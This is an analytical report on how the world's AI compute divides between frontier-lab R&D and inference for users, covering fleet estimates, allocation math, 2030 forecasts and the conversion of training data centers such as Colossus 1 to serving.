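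The OpenAI figure is among the most reliable, because the company disclosed its power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI converted this to H100e using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling as OpenAI's fleet grew. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion and got 1.64 million H100e, which is 6% lower. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) keeps most of its chips at two well-documented sites in Memphis, so its estimated range is narrow.

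Anthropic's figure comes mainly from a memo by its rival OpenAI, which put Anthropic's compute at 1.4 gigawatts. Some physical evidence suggests that this is roughly right. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. A Mississippi site with another 200,000 H100e may also have been Anthropic's, and the company rented Nvidia and Google chips elsewhere.

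DeepMind's and Meta Superintelligence Labs' compute is the hardest to estimate, because their parent companies own huge fleets of chips and outsiders have to guess how much of each fleet goes to the lab. The boundary between lab and parent is also unclear, since some of DeepMind's research may support Google's advertising and search.

### From capacity to a share of the world

Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but buyers hadn't installed all of them. About 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave reported a delay of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by late 2025. That favors the higher figure, although chip sellers sometimes book a sale before the cloud company takes delivery.

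The rest of the calculation needs two shares from the labs' accounts. In 2025, R&D took between half and 64% of OpenAI's compute, depending on the estimate, and 60–63% of Anthropic's. A range of 50–70% covers both and leaves some room for labs with fewer paying customers. Final training runs took 9.6–22.6% of R&D compute at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. The steps are then:

five labs' share of world compute = 6.13 million ÷ 16 million ≈ 38%

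frontier R&D = 38% × (50% to 70%) ≈ 19% to 27%

final training runs = (19% to 27%) × (9.6% to 22.6%) ≈ 2% to 6%

With only 12 million H100e operating, every share rises by a third.

| Share of world AI compute, end of 2025 | 16 million H100e operating | 12 million H100e operating |
|---|---|---|
| All use by the five labs | 38% | 51% |
| R&D at the five labs | 19–27% | 26–36% |
| Their final training runs | 2–6% | 2–8% |

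The right-hand column is probably too high, because it reduces the world total to account for a longer delay but does not reduce the labs' capacity. A longer delay would also mean that the labs had fewer chips running, particularly at Google and Meta, where the estimates start from what the parent company bought. OpenAI's figure would fall too, because more of its 1.9 gigawatts would consist of older, less efficient chips.

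The weakest assumption is that all five labs divide their compute as OpenAI and Anthropic do. DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI account for 52% of the five labs' combined capacity, and none of the three publishes a split. If R&D took only 30% of their compute, frontier R&D would be as little as 16% of the world total, and if it took 90%, the figure could reach 30%. Even these rather extreme cases don't change the answer much, so "between a sixth and a third" is a fair summary for anyone who distrusts the narrower range.

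The R&D shares are also based on a year of spending, while the capacities count chips in December. If labs serve users on cheaper, older hardware and keep their newest chips for research, R&D's share of H100e could differ from its share of dollars. The final-run range is even less reliable, because it comes from one frontier lab in 2024 and two small Chinese developers.

The table excludes compute that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI thinks this might be as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, or about 440,000 H100e. Including it would raise the share of world compute tied to the five labs from 38% to 41%. All of it would be inference, so frontier R&D compute would not change.

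Electricity offers a rough check on the world total of 16 million H100e. At OpenAI's ratio of computing capacity to power, that total would draw about 17 gigawatts, compared with McKinsey's figure of 44 gigawatts for AI in 2025. Cooling and older chips would explain part of the difference. McKinsey probably also counts equipment or capacity that Epoch AI leaves out, in which case the two are dividing different totals between training and inference, and their shares are hard to compare.

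These numbers are all a year old, and the labs' share has probably risen since. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, and Epoch AI expected a similar pattern in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18% of the world's 16 million H100e. If both quadrupled their compute in 2026 while the world total tripled, they would have about 24% by the end of the year. Some of their growth comes from existing chips. Anthropic agreed this year to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100e. A deal like that changes the labs' ranking in the table but not the table's total.

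### What the other chips do

On the 16-million estimate, nearly 10 million H100e were used for something other than frontier AI. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown of those uses, but some of the large ones can be identified.

Recommender systems also use many AI chips. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, including chips it had bought but not yet installed, and outside estimates for mid-2025 split its fleet about evenly between frontier AI and recommenders. The systems that pick posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram may therefore have had close to a million H100e, nearly as much as Anthropic used in total. They now run on large transformers, the kind of network behind language models. On the 2024 Nvidia call, Huang called recommender systems the largest software engine in the world, and Kress listed consumer internet companies among Nvidia's biggest groups of customers.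 Most of this work is inference, because the system has to rank items whenever someone opens the app, but companies also retrain the models as tastes and catalogs change.

Google had about 4 million H100e in operation, and DeepMind used perhaps 40% of that. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which sells Gemini to companies and rents chips to outsiders, including some frontier labs. Anthropic's rented Google chips are already in the table under Anthropic, so the 2.4 million H100e that DeepMind didn't use can't all count as non-frontier.

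Less is known about other cloud customers. Kress's examples in 2024 included fraud detection at American Express, drug discovery at Recursion and the development of self-driving cars. Carmakers and their suppliers accounted for more than $1 billion of Nvidia's data center revenue that year, about 2% of the total, and much of it was for training. Governments in Japan, Canada and France were backing infrastructure for models in their own languages, which also involves training. Deloitte expects companies to spend more than $50 billion in 2026 on AI hardware for their own premises, and thinks post-training is a particular reason to buy it.

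Nvidia's sales by type of customer don't show how much compute goes to frontier labs. In *Nvidia CEO*, Phillips (2026) reports Huang as saying that customers outside the five biggest cloud companies now make up 40% of Nvidia's business. (The match with the 2024 inference figure is a coincidence.) Consistent with this, TrendForce forecasts that the five largest North American cloud companies will account for over 60% of demand for Nvidia's newest rack-scale servers. But a customer outside the top five may still supply a frontier lab, as CoreWeave does when it rents chips to OpenAI, and the top five rent to customers ranging from Anthropic to small startups.

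Smaller developers of language models devote most of their compute to R&D, if MiniMax and Z.ai are typical, but each uses a tiny share of the world's compute. At $2 per chip-hour, MiniMax's $142 million for nine months would rent about 11,000 H100e, less than a thousandth of the world total. It would take hundreds of such companies to affect the global split. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, probably shift that split toward inference, because one developer trains the model and thousands of companies run it. Some of those companies first train it further by fine-tuning, usually on a small scale. Models for images, video, biology and robotics account for another part of the remaining compute.

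The frontier labs' 19–27% is therefore a minimum for R&D's share of compute worldwide. If a fifth of the other compute also went to training and development, the global share would be 31–39%. If half did, it would be 50–58%. Futurum's 41% would be right if roughly a quarter to a third of the other compute were R&D, and Liang's even split would be right if 38–50% were. The first range seems plausible for a mixture of recommenders, cloud customers and small developers. The second looks high, because much of that compute serves user requests, but no published data rule it out.

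### Why two opposite-sounding claims can both be true

Two common claims, that inference is most of AI compute and that Anthropic spends most of its compute on R&D, can both be true because Anthropic has only roughly 7% of the world's operating capacity. If the five frontier labs each devoted 60% of their compute to R&D and everyone else devoted 30%, R&D would take about 42% of the world's total and inference for users about 58%.

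The claims may also be based on different classifications of the same work. A chip designer that classifies demand by type of computation would count generating text during reinforcement learning as inference, while Anthropic counts it as R&D in its accounts. As labs rely more on such methods, a lab could spend more on both inference and R&D without serving more customers.

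## Why has inference grown since 2023, and will its share keep rising?

The world runs far more inference than it did in 2023 because more people use AI, newer models write much more text before answering, and agents now work on tasks for hours. Inference won't necessarily keep taking a larger share of the chips, because the revenue from serving models also pays for R&D compute, which has been growing quickly too.

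### More users, and more tokens for each

By May 2026 Google was handling 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The newsletter Exponential View put the worldwide total at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Both had grown roughly tenfold in a year. Google's count very likely includes input text as well as the text its models generate, and many of its tokens come from short summaries in search results, so it's a poor guide to the number of chips involved.

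New users explain only part of the growth. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled. If the number of regular users doubled in the year that tokens rose tenfold, tokens per user rose about fivefold. Some people use far more. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 23 million per employee per day, equivalent to some 2,600 ordinary chatbot queries.

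Reasoning models, which appeared in September 2024, write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so each task takes many more tokens. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that these tokens were at first priced at 10 to 80 times those of ordinary models, but that after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, the ratio fell from 83 to 0.51 within two quarters. Users then had little of their earlier reason to limit how many tokens they used.

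A model can also make several attempts at the same question. If it succeeds with probability p each time, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time would have an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, using ten times the compute. Someone still has to pick out the right answer, which is easy for code that must pass a test and hard for a legal opinion.

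### Agents and long contexts

An agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser, and at each step the model needs the history of the task so far. According to Artificial Analysis, which tests models and hardware, tool results typically make the context much longer, outputs are often only a few hundred tokens, and the same opening text is repeated every turn. Operators cache intermediate results for that text to avoid recomputing them, but the chip must still read the cache for every token it generates. For the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI calculates that each of these reads is about 280 megabytes per user at a context of 8,500 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, it would be more than 4 gigabytes.

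Chips generate far fewer tokens per second when prompts are long. Epoch AI estimates that the newest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with the 25,000-token prompts typical of coding agents, and only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. An agent deep into a task can therefore need forty times as much hardware per generated token as a chatbot.

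Better hardware has offset some of this. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that counts memory and the connections between chips as well as peak speed. If inference had kept a constant share of the world's chips, agents could still have done 4.6 times as much work. Fast growth in tokens is therefore weak evidence that inference's share rose.

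Demand has probably grown even faster. In May, Epoch AI estimated that capacity to serve a given model was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand roughly tenfold, though it called its demand figures imperfect proxies. Labs can help close such a gap by moving chips out of research, but only until they have none left to move. A lab that already serves customers with half its chips can at most double its output this way. Smaller models, more efficient software and higher prices have to close the rest of the gap. Anthropic has already lowered customers' limits at peak hours and offered them incentives to work at other times.

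When customers pay by usage, a lab can use the revenue to keep renting more chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving compute for each dollar of revenue, which left much of the rest for R&D.

### Smaller final runs, more research

R&D compute can grow while final training runs shrink, as OpenAI's example in 2025 suggests. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion that year.

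Before reasoning models, labs typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models let a lab reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, the lab spends $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, while post-training stays at $2 million.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. But that would have taken more experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and more training tasks than OpenAI had ready. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and OpenAI was under market pressure to release GPT-5, so it post-trained a smaller model as far as it could and released that.

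The saving couldn't last because labs could quickly scale up post-training compute, by tenfold every four months according to one estimate that Epoch AI cites. At that rate, post-training that started with a hundredth of pretraining's compute would match it in eight months. After that, any large increase in post-training compute would also greatly increase the total for the run. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

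Much of the new R&D compute goes to inference, both in reinforcement learning and in the work researchers hand to agents. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values the researchers' usage at the prices customers would pay. Twelve doublings would multiply it by about 4,000, so the pace can't continue for long, but even a few more could make it a noticeable part of the research budget. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, separates this internal use from inference for outside users. Only the outside use raises serving's share.

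### Cheaper tokens

A fall in the cost of a token lowers spending on inference only if usage grows too little to offset it. Estimates of the fall differ enormously, mostly because they hold different things constant. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 list prices and found that individual models' prices fell about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, while the price of a given level of capability fell about 40% a year (95% interval about 10% to 59%). All of that second fall came from better models arriving at similar prices, since the average price of the models on sale rose.

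Zhu also reviews an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of completing a given task has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's own data show no clear decline per completed task, but they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, too few to refute the estimate. The estimates also apply to different customers. Someone who keeps doing the same job with the cheapest adequate model saves a great deal, while someone who always moves to the best model pays about as much per token as before and probably uses more tokens.

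List prices may also understate how far costs have fallen. Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on serving rose sixfold, which suggests that its serving costs fell much faster than its prices.

### Pretraining speeds up again

OpenAI's results since 2025 suggest that pretraining is not the declining part of the budget it appeared to be that year. In November 2026 the company published the log-perplexity of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower number is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) puts GPT-4 at about 0.91 and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, which means the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 40% to 47%.

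Most of that improvement is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organization METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and takes about one at the new rate.

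Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text and that changes in how models divide text into tokens may have affected the perplexity scores. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. But the slow stretch fits the account of GPT-5 well, since OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came almost entirely from post-training.

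The data don't show how much compute produced the gains. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used chips that had become available in the meantime. If so, the jump is partly a one-time catch-up. Pachocki is more optimistic and thinks it conceivable that many fundamental advances in pretraining will come in quick succession as soon as 2027. Either way, using chips for pretraining now improves models more than it seemed to in 2025, which gives labs a reason to buy more chips. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects the big labs to keep investing in pretraining.

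### Why a lab might spend similar amounts on both

In early 2024 OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. A large model at the time was trained on around 10 trillion tokens, and each training token took about three times as much compute as an inference token. A year of inference therefore used about the same amount of compute as one training run. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that this was more than a coincidence.

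A lab can improve a model's performance by using more compute in training or in inference. It can train a small model for longer, or on a larger model's output, and then use less compute to run it. Or it can train less and let the model reason longer or make more attempts. As a rule of thumb, ten times as much training compute allows a tenfold cut in inference compute at the same performance.

Suppose a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If it multiplies training compute by ten and divides inference compute by ten, it uses 10 + 10 = 20 units instead of 101, and users notice no difference. A lab that uses 100 units for training and 1 for inference can save the same amount by doing the reverse. Under this rule, an equal split uses the least compute.

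The trade need not be even. Let T be training compute and I inference compute, and suppose that multiplying training by 10^β lets the lab divide inference by 10^α. If the lab moves a fraction t of that distance, its total becomes:

total = T × 10^(βt) + I × 10^(−αt)

At the cheapest split, a small move in either direction saves nothing, so the slope of this expression at t = 0 must be zero. That gives:

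β × T = α × I

training's share = T ÷ (T + I) = α ÷ (α + β)

If using ten times as much training compute cuts inference compute by a factor of 100, then β = 1 and α = 2, and training should get two-thirds of the compute. α and β would have to differ by a factor of ten for training to need ten times as much compute as inference, or the reverse.

Epoch AI's evidence on the size of the tradeoff comes from Villalobos and Atkinson's 2023 review of the techniques. Applying the formula to their figures gives the shares in the last column.

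| Technique | Training compute traded (powers of ten) | Inference compute traded (powers of ten) | Implied training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model for longer | 1.2 | 0.7 | 37% |
| Removing unneeded parameters | about 1 | about 1 | 50% |
| Tree search, as in game-playing programs | 1.6 | 1.6 | 50% |
| Repeated attempts, costly to check | 1 | 1.45 | 59% |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 67% |

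These are maximum ranges, so the shares reflect an average rate of exchange. The formula strictly requires the rate at a lab's current operating point, which no outsider knows.

### How well the labs fit

How well the theory fits OpenAI's spending depends on what counts as training. In 2024 OpenAI spent roughly $480 million on final training runs and $1.8 billion on serving, so final runs were 21% of the two combined, well below the range in the table. Counting all R&D compute as training raises its share to 74%, somewhat above the range. The theory concerns the compute that goes into a particular model, which favors counting only final runs. But experiments also make models cheaper to train and serve, so part of their cost belongs in the calculation too, though not all of it, because later models also benefit.

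Growth also distorts the comparison, because a lab pays for R&D before the resulting models earn anything. Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on R&D compute in the first half of 2026 and $2.4 billion on serving, so R&D was 73% of the total. If serving costs rise by another 135% over the following year, as they did over the previous one, they will reach $5.6 billion in the first half of 2027. The same $6.5 billion of R&D would be only 54% of the total if it were combined with that later serving cost.

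Z.ai doesn't fit at all, since it uses 95% of its compute for R&D. It handles little of its models' inference itself, so it saves little by making them cheaper to run.

OpenAI and Anthropic spend comparable amounts on training and inference, as the theory predicts, where "comparable" means within a factor of ten. The theory gives good reason to doubt that a large lab would devote 95% of its compute to either use for long, but it can't determine whether inference will end up with 40% or 70%.

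It could also fail if labs run out of ways to reduce inference compute by training more, because growing demand would then push inference's share up unchecked. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* suggests that labs can still make some of these trades. The researchers fitted their model to 106 small language models and found that a developer who plans for repeated attempts at each problem should train a much smaller model on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The advantage remained after fine-tuning. However, the largest of those models had 901 million parameters, and frontier labs already train well past the Chinchilla ratio.

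### What the forecasts for 2030 assume

Futurum Group expects inference to make up 71.7% of spending in its market segment in 2030, with $106.8 billion against $42.2 billion for training. McKinsey's electricity projection puts inference at 60% that year. The gap comes mainly from their starting points, since Futurum puts inference at 59% in 2025 and McKinsey puts it at 48%. Futurum has inference growing 35.8% a year and training 21.0%, and McKinsey's figures imply nearly the same rates, about 35% and 22%. Starting from Deloitte's two-thirds share for 2026, Futurum's growth rates would bring inference to 76% in 2030.

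A forecast of 70–80% is therefore right only if inference starts with a high share and keeps growing faster than training. Such a lasting gap in growth looks doubtful for frontier labs. Futurum projects that training will grow 21% a year, but OpenAI's R&D compute spending roughly doubled in 2025, and Anthropic's grew fivefold in the year to mid-2026. Growth in both labs' R&D spending will eventually slow, but so will growth in their spending on serving.

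R&D compute could keep pace with serving compute if labs reinvest their revenue in it. If a lab spends a fraction s of its revenue on serving compute and a fraction r on R&D compute, serving's share of that spending is s ÷ (s + r). This share doesn't depend on total revenue, so revenue growth alone doesn't change it. The last two rows of this table are hypothetical.

| Lab | Serving compute, % of revenue | R&D compute, % of revenue | Serving's share |
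|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | 46–50% | 81% | 36–38% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 15% | 40% | 27% |
| Lab with high margins and little R&D | 15% | 6% | 71% |
| Lab with low margins and moderate R&D | 50% | 20% | 71% |

The last row shows the more believable way for inference's share to reach 70%. Competition would push down prices until serving took half of revenue, and shareholders would hold R&D compute to a fifth of revenue. Many mature technology companies look something like that, but no frontier lab does yet. R&D would keep pace only if extra research kept producing models that customers would pay more for. The pretraining results are evidence that it will, but they cover only one company and less than a year.

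Chip supply limits both scenarios. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A lab that quadruples its compute every year must therefore keep taking a larger share of the total, and Epoch AI points out that speeding up the whole buildout would be hard when AI capital expenditure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Research and serving would then compete for the same chips. Anthropic limited customers' usage at peak hours while using most of its compute for R&D, so it evidently didn't give customers priority for every chip.

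Forecasts of high inference demand also depend on there being enough paid work for AI agents. Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, enough to work more hours than all US knowledge workers combined. If businesses can't find that much useful work for them, labs will have spare chips for research or will order fewer.

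Serving's share of the world's AI compute depends on how large the labs become. Suppose that in 2030 the five frontier labs use 60% of the world's AI compute, up from about 38%, and that everyone else devotes 30% of theirs to R&D. If the labs still put 60% of their compute into R&D, serving would take 52% of the world total. To raise that to 72%, the labs would have to cut R&D to about 27% of their compute, less than half its present share.

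## Can chips and data centers built for training serve users instead?

Nearly any chip that can train a language model can also run one, because every training step includes the forward pass that produces an answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both served users on hardware meant for training. The network that joins a training cluster's tens of thousands of chips loses most of its value when the cluster switches to serving users.

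### What each workload needs

In a large pretraining run, many copies of the model process different text at the same time. Every few seconds, all the copies must combine their changes to the parameters before any can continue, so one slow chip or congested link delays the whole cluster. For a model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters, those changes come to 200 gigabytes per copy. Deloitte notes that most pretraining has therefore taken place in a single building or campus, though AI companies can increasingly spread the work over several sites. It also warns that one failed component could destroy all the work so far, but labs limit that loss by saving the model regularly. Training sites can be far from any city because no user is waiting for a reply.

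Serving needs much smaller groups of chips than training does. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in 8 bits. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them can hold the model and still have room for users' conversations. A cluster of 220,000 H100s could run nearly 14,000 copies, and no copy would have to wait for another.

The chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast each copy reads a prompt, while memory speed usually limits how fast it writes the answer. The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but it can fetch only 3.35 trillion bytes. Each one-byte parameter takes two operations per token, which gives:

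users needed to keep the chip busy ≈ 1,979 ÷ (2 × 3.35) ≈ 295

With a single user, the arithmetic units would be busy about 0.3% of the time. Operators can't always reach the 295 simultaneous users needed to keep them fully busy, because each conversation takes up memory and sharing slows everyone's answers. A chatbot has to write at least as fast as people read, and programmers want their coding agents to be much faster.

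### Which parts keep their value

Accelerators and their memory are nearly as useful for serving users as for training, and fast memory can be more useful. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but reads its memory 43% faster, so it can generate up to 43% more tokens a second when memory speed is the limit. Labs also have much of the necessary software, since their models already generate text on research chips during reinforcement learning.

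Links within a server or rack stay useful for serving because they join the chips that hold one copy of the model. The network between racks is used much less. Some operators process prompts on one group of chips and generate answers on another, so they must send each conversation's cached results across the network. The 400-gigabit connection typical for an H100 could send Kimi K2.6's cache for an 8,500-token conversation in 6 milliseconds, and for 128,000 tokens in less than a tenth of a second. Serving never requires the whole cluster to exchange data at once, so a lab that bought chips only for serving could spend less on the network between racks, which is a risk for networking suppliers.

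A training site's power and cooling systems remain useful as long as the same chips stay in the building, but they may not suit newer hardware for serving users. Deloitte says Nvidia's Rubin CPX, a product for reading prompts, needs 370 kilowatts per rack, almost three times as much as Nvidia's training version. The site may also need more backup power, because an outage cuts off customers immediately, while a training run can resume from its last saved copy.

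A training site far from users can still serve them with little added delay. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the round trip to a user 3,000 kilometers away adds 30 milliseconds to a reply that may take ten seconds to write. That delay matters for live voice conversation, but hardly at all for a coding agent that works for an hour. National borders can be a bigger obstacle. Anthropic writes in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need computing capacity in their own region. A training site in Indiana may therefore be of no use to a European hospital.

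### OpenAI's surge in March 2025

OpenAI moved chips from research to serving users after it added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025. Users rushed to make pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and at one point ChatGPT gained a million users in under an hour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joked that the demand was melting the company's GPUs (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT’s viral image-generation AI is ‘melting’ OpenAI’s GPUs*).

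OpenAI borrowed computing power from its research division to keep the service running, according to Digital Watch's *Sam Altman says GPT-4o demand overwhelmed OpenAI’s GPU supply*. It also limited how much people could use the generator. Windows Central's *OpenAI was forced to do a lot of unnatural things* adds that free users got the generator late and that OpenAI slowed the release of other features. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many chips it moved or for how long. This is good evidence that a lab can reassign chips during a surge, but the borrowed chips evidently weren't enough to meet demand.

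### Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1

A much larger transfer began in May 2026. Elon Musk's xAI had built the Colossus 1 data center in 2024 and used it to train its Grok models. On May 6 Anthropic announced that it would rent the whole site from SpaceX, xAI's new owner. Colossus 1 had more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Its computing power, about 300,000 H100e, equaled a quarter of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025.

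Anthropic expected access within a month. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes a ramp-up through May and June at a reduced fee, so the handover, including the change of tenant and software, probably took four to eight weeks. It must have helped that Anthropic already ran Claude on Nvidia GPUs.

#### Why SpaceX gave it up

Musk wrote that he was comfortable leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic because SpaceX had already moved training to its newer Colossus 2, according to Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026). In a less flattering Bloomberg account, cited in The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, SpaceX had wanted to train Grok on three sites together but ran into communication delays between Colossus 1 and two campuses more than 10 miles away. The site's aging network equipment is a likelier cause than the distance, since a signal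 covers 10 miles of fiber in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

The mixture of chips also made training harder. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites an estimate by the brokerage Mirae Asset Securities that the site had about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 of the newer GB200s. In synchronized training, the fast chips finish each step early and wait for the slow ones. The brokerage estimated xAI's utilization at 11%, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google.

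The mix of chips can explain only a small part of that gap. Each Blackwell GPU in a GB200 has about 2.5 times the computing capacity of an H100. If all of them slowed to the speed of an H100, the cluster would lose 12% of its capacity, or 20% if Mirae Asset counted two-GPU modules rather than individual GPUs. The rest of the gap must come from the network, the software or a shortage of work. Grok's monthly downloads had fallen from 20 million in January to 8.3 million in April, so SpaceX also needed the site less for its own users.

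These problems matter much less for serving, because an operator can run each copy of a model on a single type of chip. A site could therefore serve Claude well even if it worked poorly for training Grok.

#### What Anthropic used it for

Anthropic said the site would directly improve capacity for Pro and Max subscribers. On the day of the announcement, it doubled the five-hour usage limits for paid plans on Claude Code, its programming tool, and ended the lower peak-hour limits for Pro and Max users. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) also reports that the chips would process subscribers' requests. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) describes the capacity as being for both training and inference, though this may only mean that Anthropic was free to use it for either.

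Serving was therefore the main declared use of Colossus 1. Less is known about the capacity Anthropic rented later. By June, the agreement covered about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and 2 for $1.25 billion a month. In October, Anthropic's prospectus put the maximum cost at $120.5 billion through 2029, with payments reaching about $3.1 billion a month in December. Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice after early 2027, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026).

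Anthropic's accounts don't show how much of the $5.0 billion of third-quarter short-term compute it paid for was used to serve customers. Nearly all of that compute probably came from SpaceX, because Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the unnamed customer behind 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue that quarter, a share that Cape Fear Advisors calculate as about $5.03 billion.

Some of the chips may have been used for research. Serving users from Colossus could also have freed chips elsewhere for R&D. If so, the use of one data center is poor evidence of how a lab divides its compute.

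The rent is also evidence that hardware built for training can keep its value. At the June terms, Anthropic was paying about $5.30 per GPU-hour, compared with the $1.50–$3.00 that Denain and Wu assumed for earlier training runs. Some of the GPUs at Colossus 2 are faster than an H100, which accounts for part of the difference. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if Anthropic left. SpaceX had a motive to say this, because it was arguing that its business didn't depend on the contract. But Google was already paying it about $920 million a month for other capacity.

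### Chips designed for inference

Chip designers increasingly build hardware for inference alone, or for one stage of it. The startup Groq designed chips that keep a model's parameters in memory on the processor itself. This memory is much faster than HBM, so users get answers very quickly, but it holds very little data. Groq's first chip held 230 megabytes, so a 100-billion-parameter model at 8 bits would need about 435 chips.

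Nvidia made a $20 billion deal for Groq's technology and now combines the Groq 3 LPU with its own GPUs in its Vera Rubin systems. Fierce Network's *Nvidia GTC* (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that the combination delivers up to 35 times as much inference per megawatt as GPUs alone. The gain is probably largest when users want very fast answers, because a GPU can then serve only a few users at once and most of its arithmetic units sit idle.

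Google now makes separate training and inference versions of its TPU, and startups such as Cerebras and Positron AI also sell chips for inference. Deloitte estimates that sales of inference-optimized chips exceeded $20 billion in 2025 and forecasts a jump in 2026. But Deloitte's list of makers includes Google and Amazon, whose chips also train Claude, so sales of chips that can only do inference are probably smaller.

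Training chips can also serve users. Specialization mostly makes the reverse difficult, because an inference chip with 230 megabytes of memory has too little room for all the intermediate results that training needs to store. But reused training chips face more competition on cost. Jack Gold, an analyst quoted by Fierce Network, expects buyers of inference hardware to be more sensitive to cost than the companies that build frontier models. If specialized systems generated even five times as many tokens per megawatt, an operator with a fixed power supply would often do better to replace its old GPUs than to keep serving on them.

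Old GPUs haven't lost their value yet, because compute is scarce. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% in 2026. Training hardware would be worth less for serving users if specialized inference chips became plentiful, or if a freeze put millions of GPUs on the market at once.

### How much could move, and how fast

R&D at the five frontier labs used about 3.1 to 4.3 million H100e at the end of 2025. All five labs serve their models on the same families of chips they use for training, so very little of that capacity is technically unfit for serving. A reasonable guess is that they could convert four-fifths of it within weeks by saving the training runs, loading finished models onto the chips and directing users' requests to them.

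No lab has tried to convert as much training compute to serving users as a training freeze would free up. The largest known conversion, Colossus 1, equaled only 7–10% of the five labs' R&D compute. But labs can convert many sites at once, and most sites could keep their current tenants, unlike Colossus 1.

Most of the remaining fifth would probably take months to switch to serving users. Some sites would need backup power or better internet connections, and some labs would have to adapt their software to unfamiliar chips. Anthropic can assign work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, but the software that does this took years of investment (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A lab that has only used Nvidia GPUs couldn't move its models to Amazon's Trainium chips in a few weeks.

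Much of the network between racks and between sites would never have an equivalent use in serving. A small number of chips might not either, because they are too old to generate more revenue than their electricity costs.

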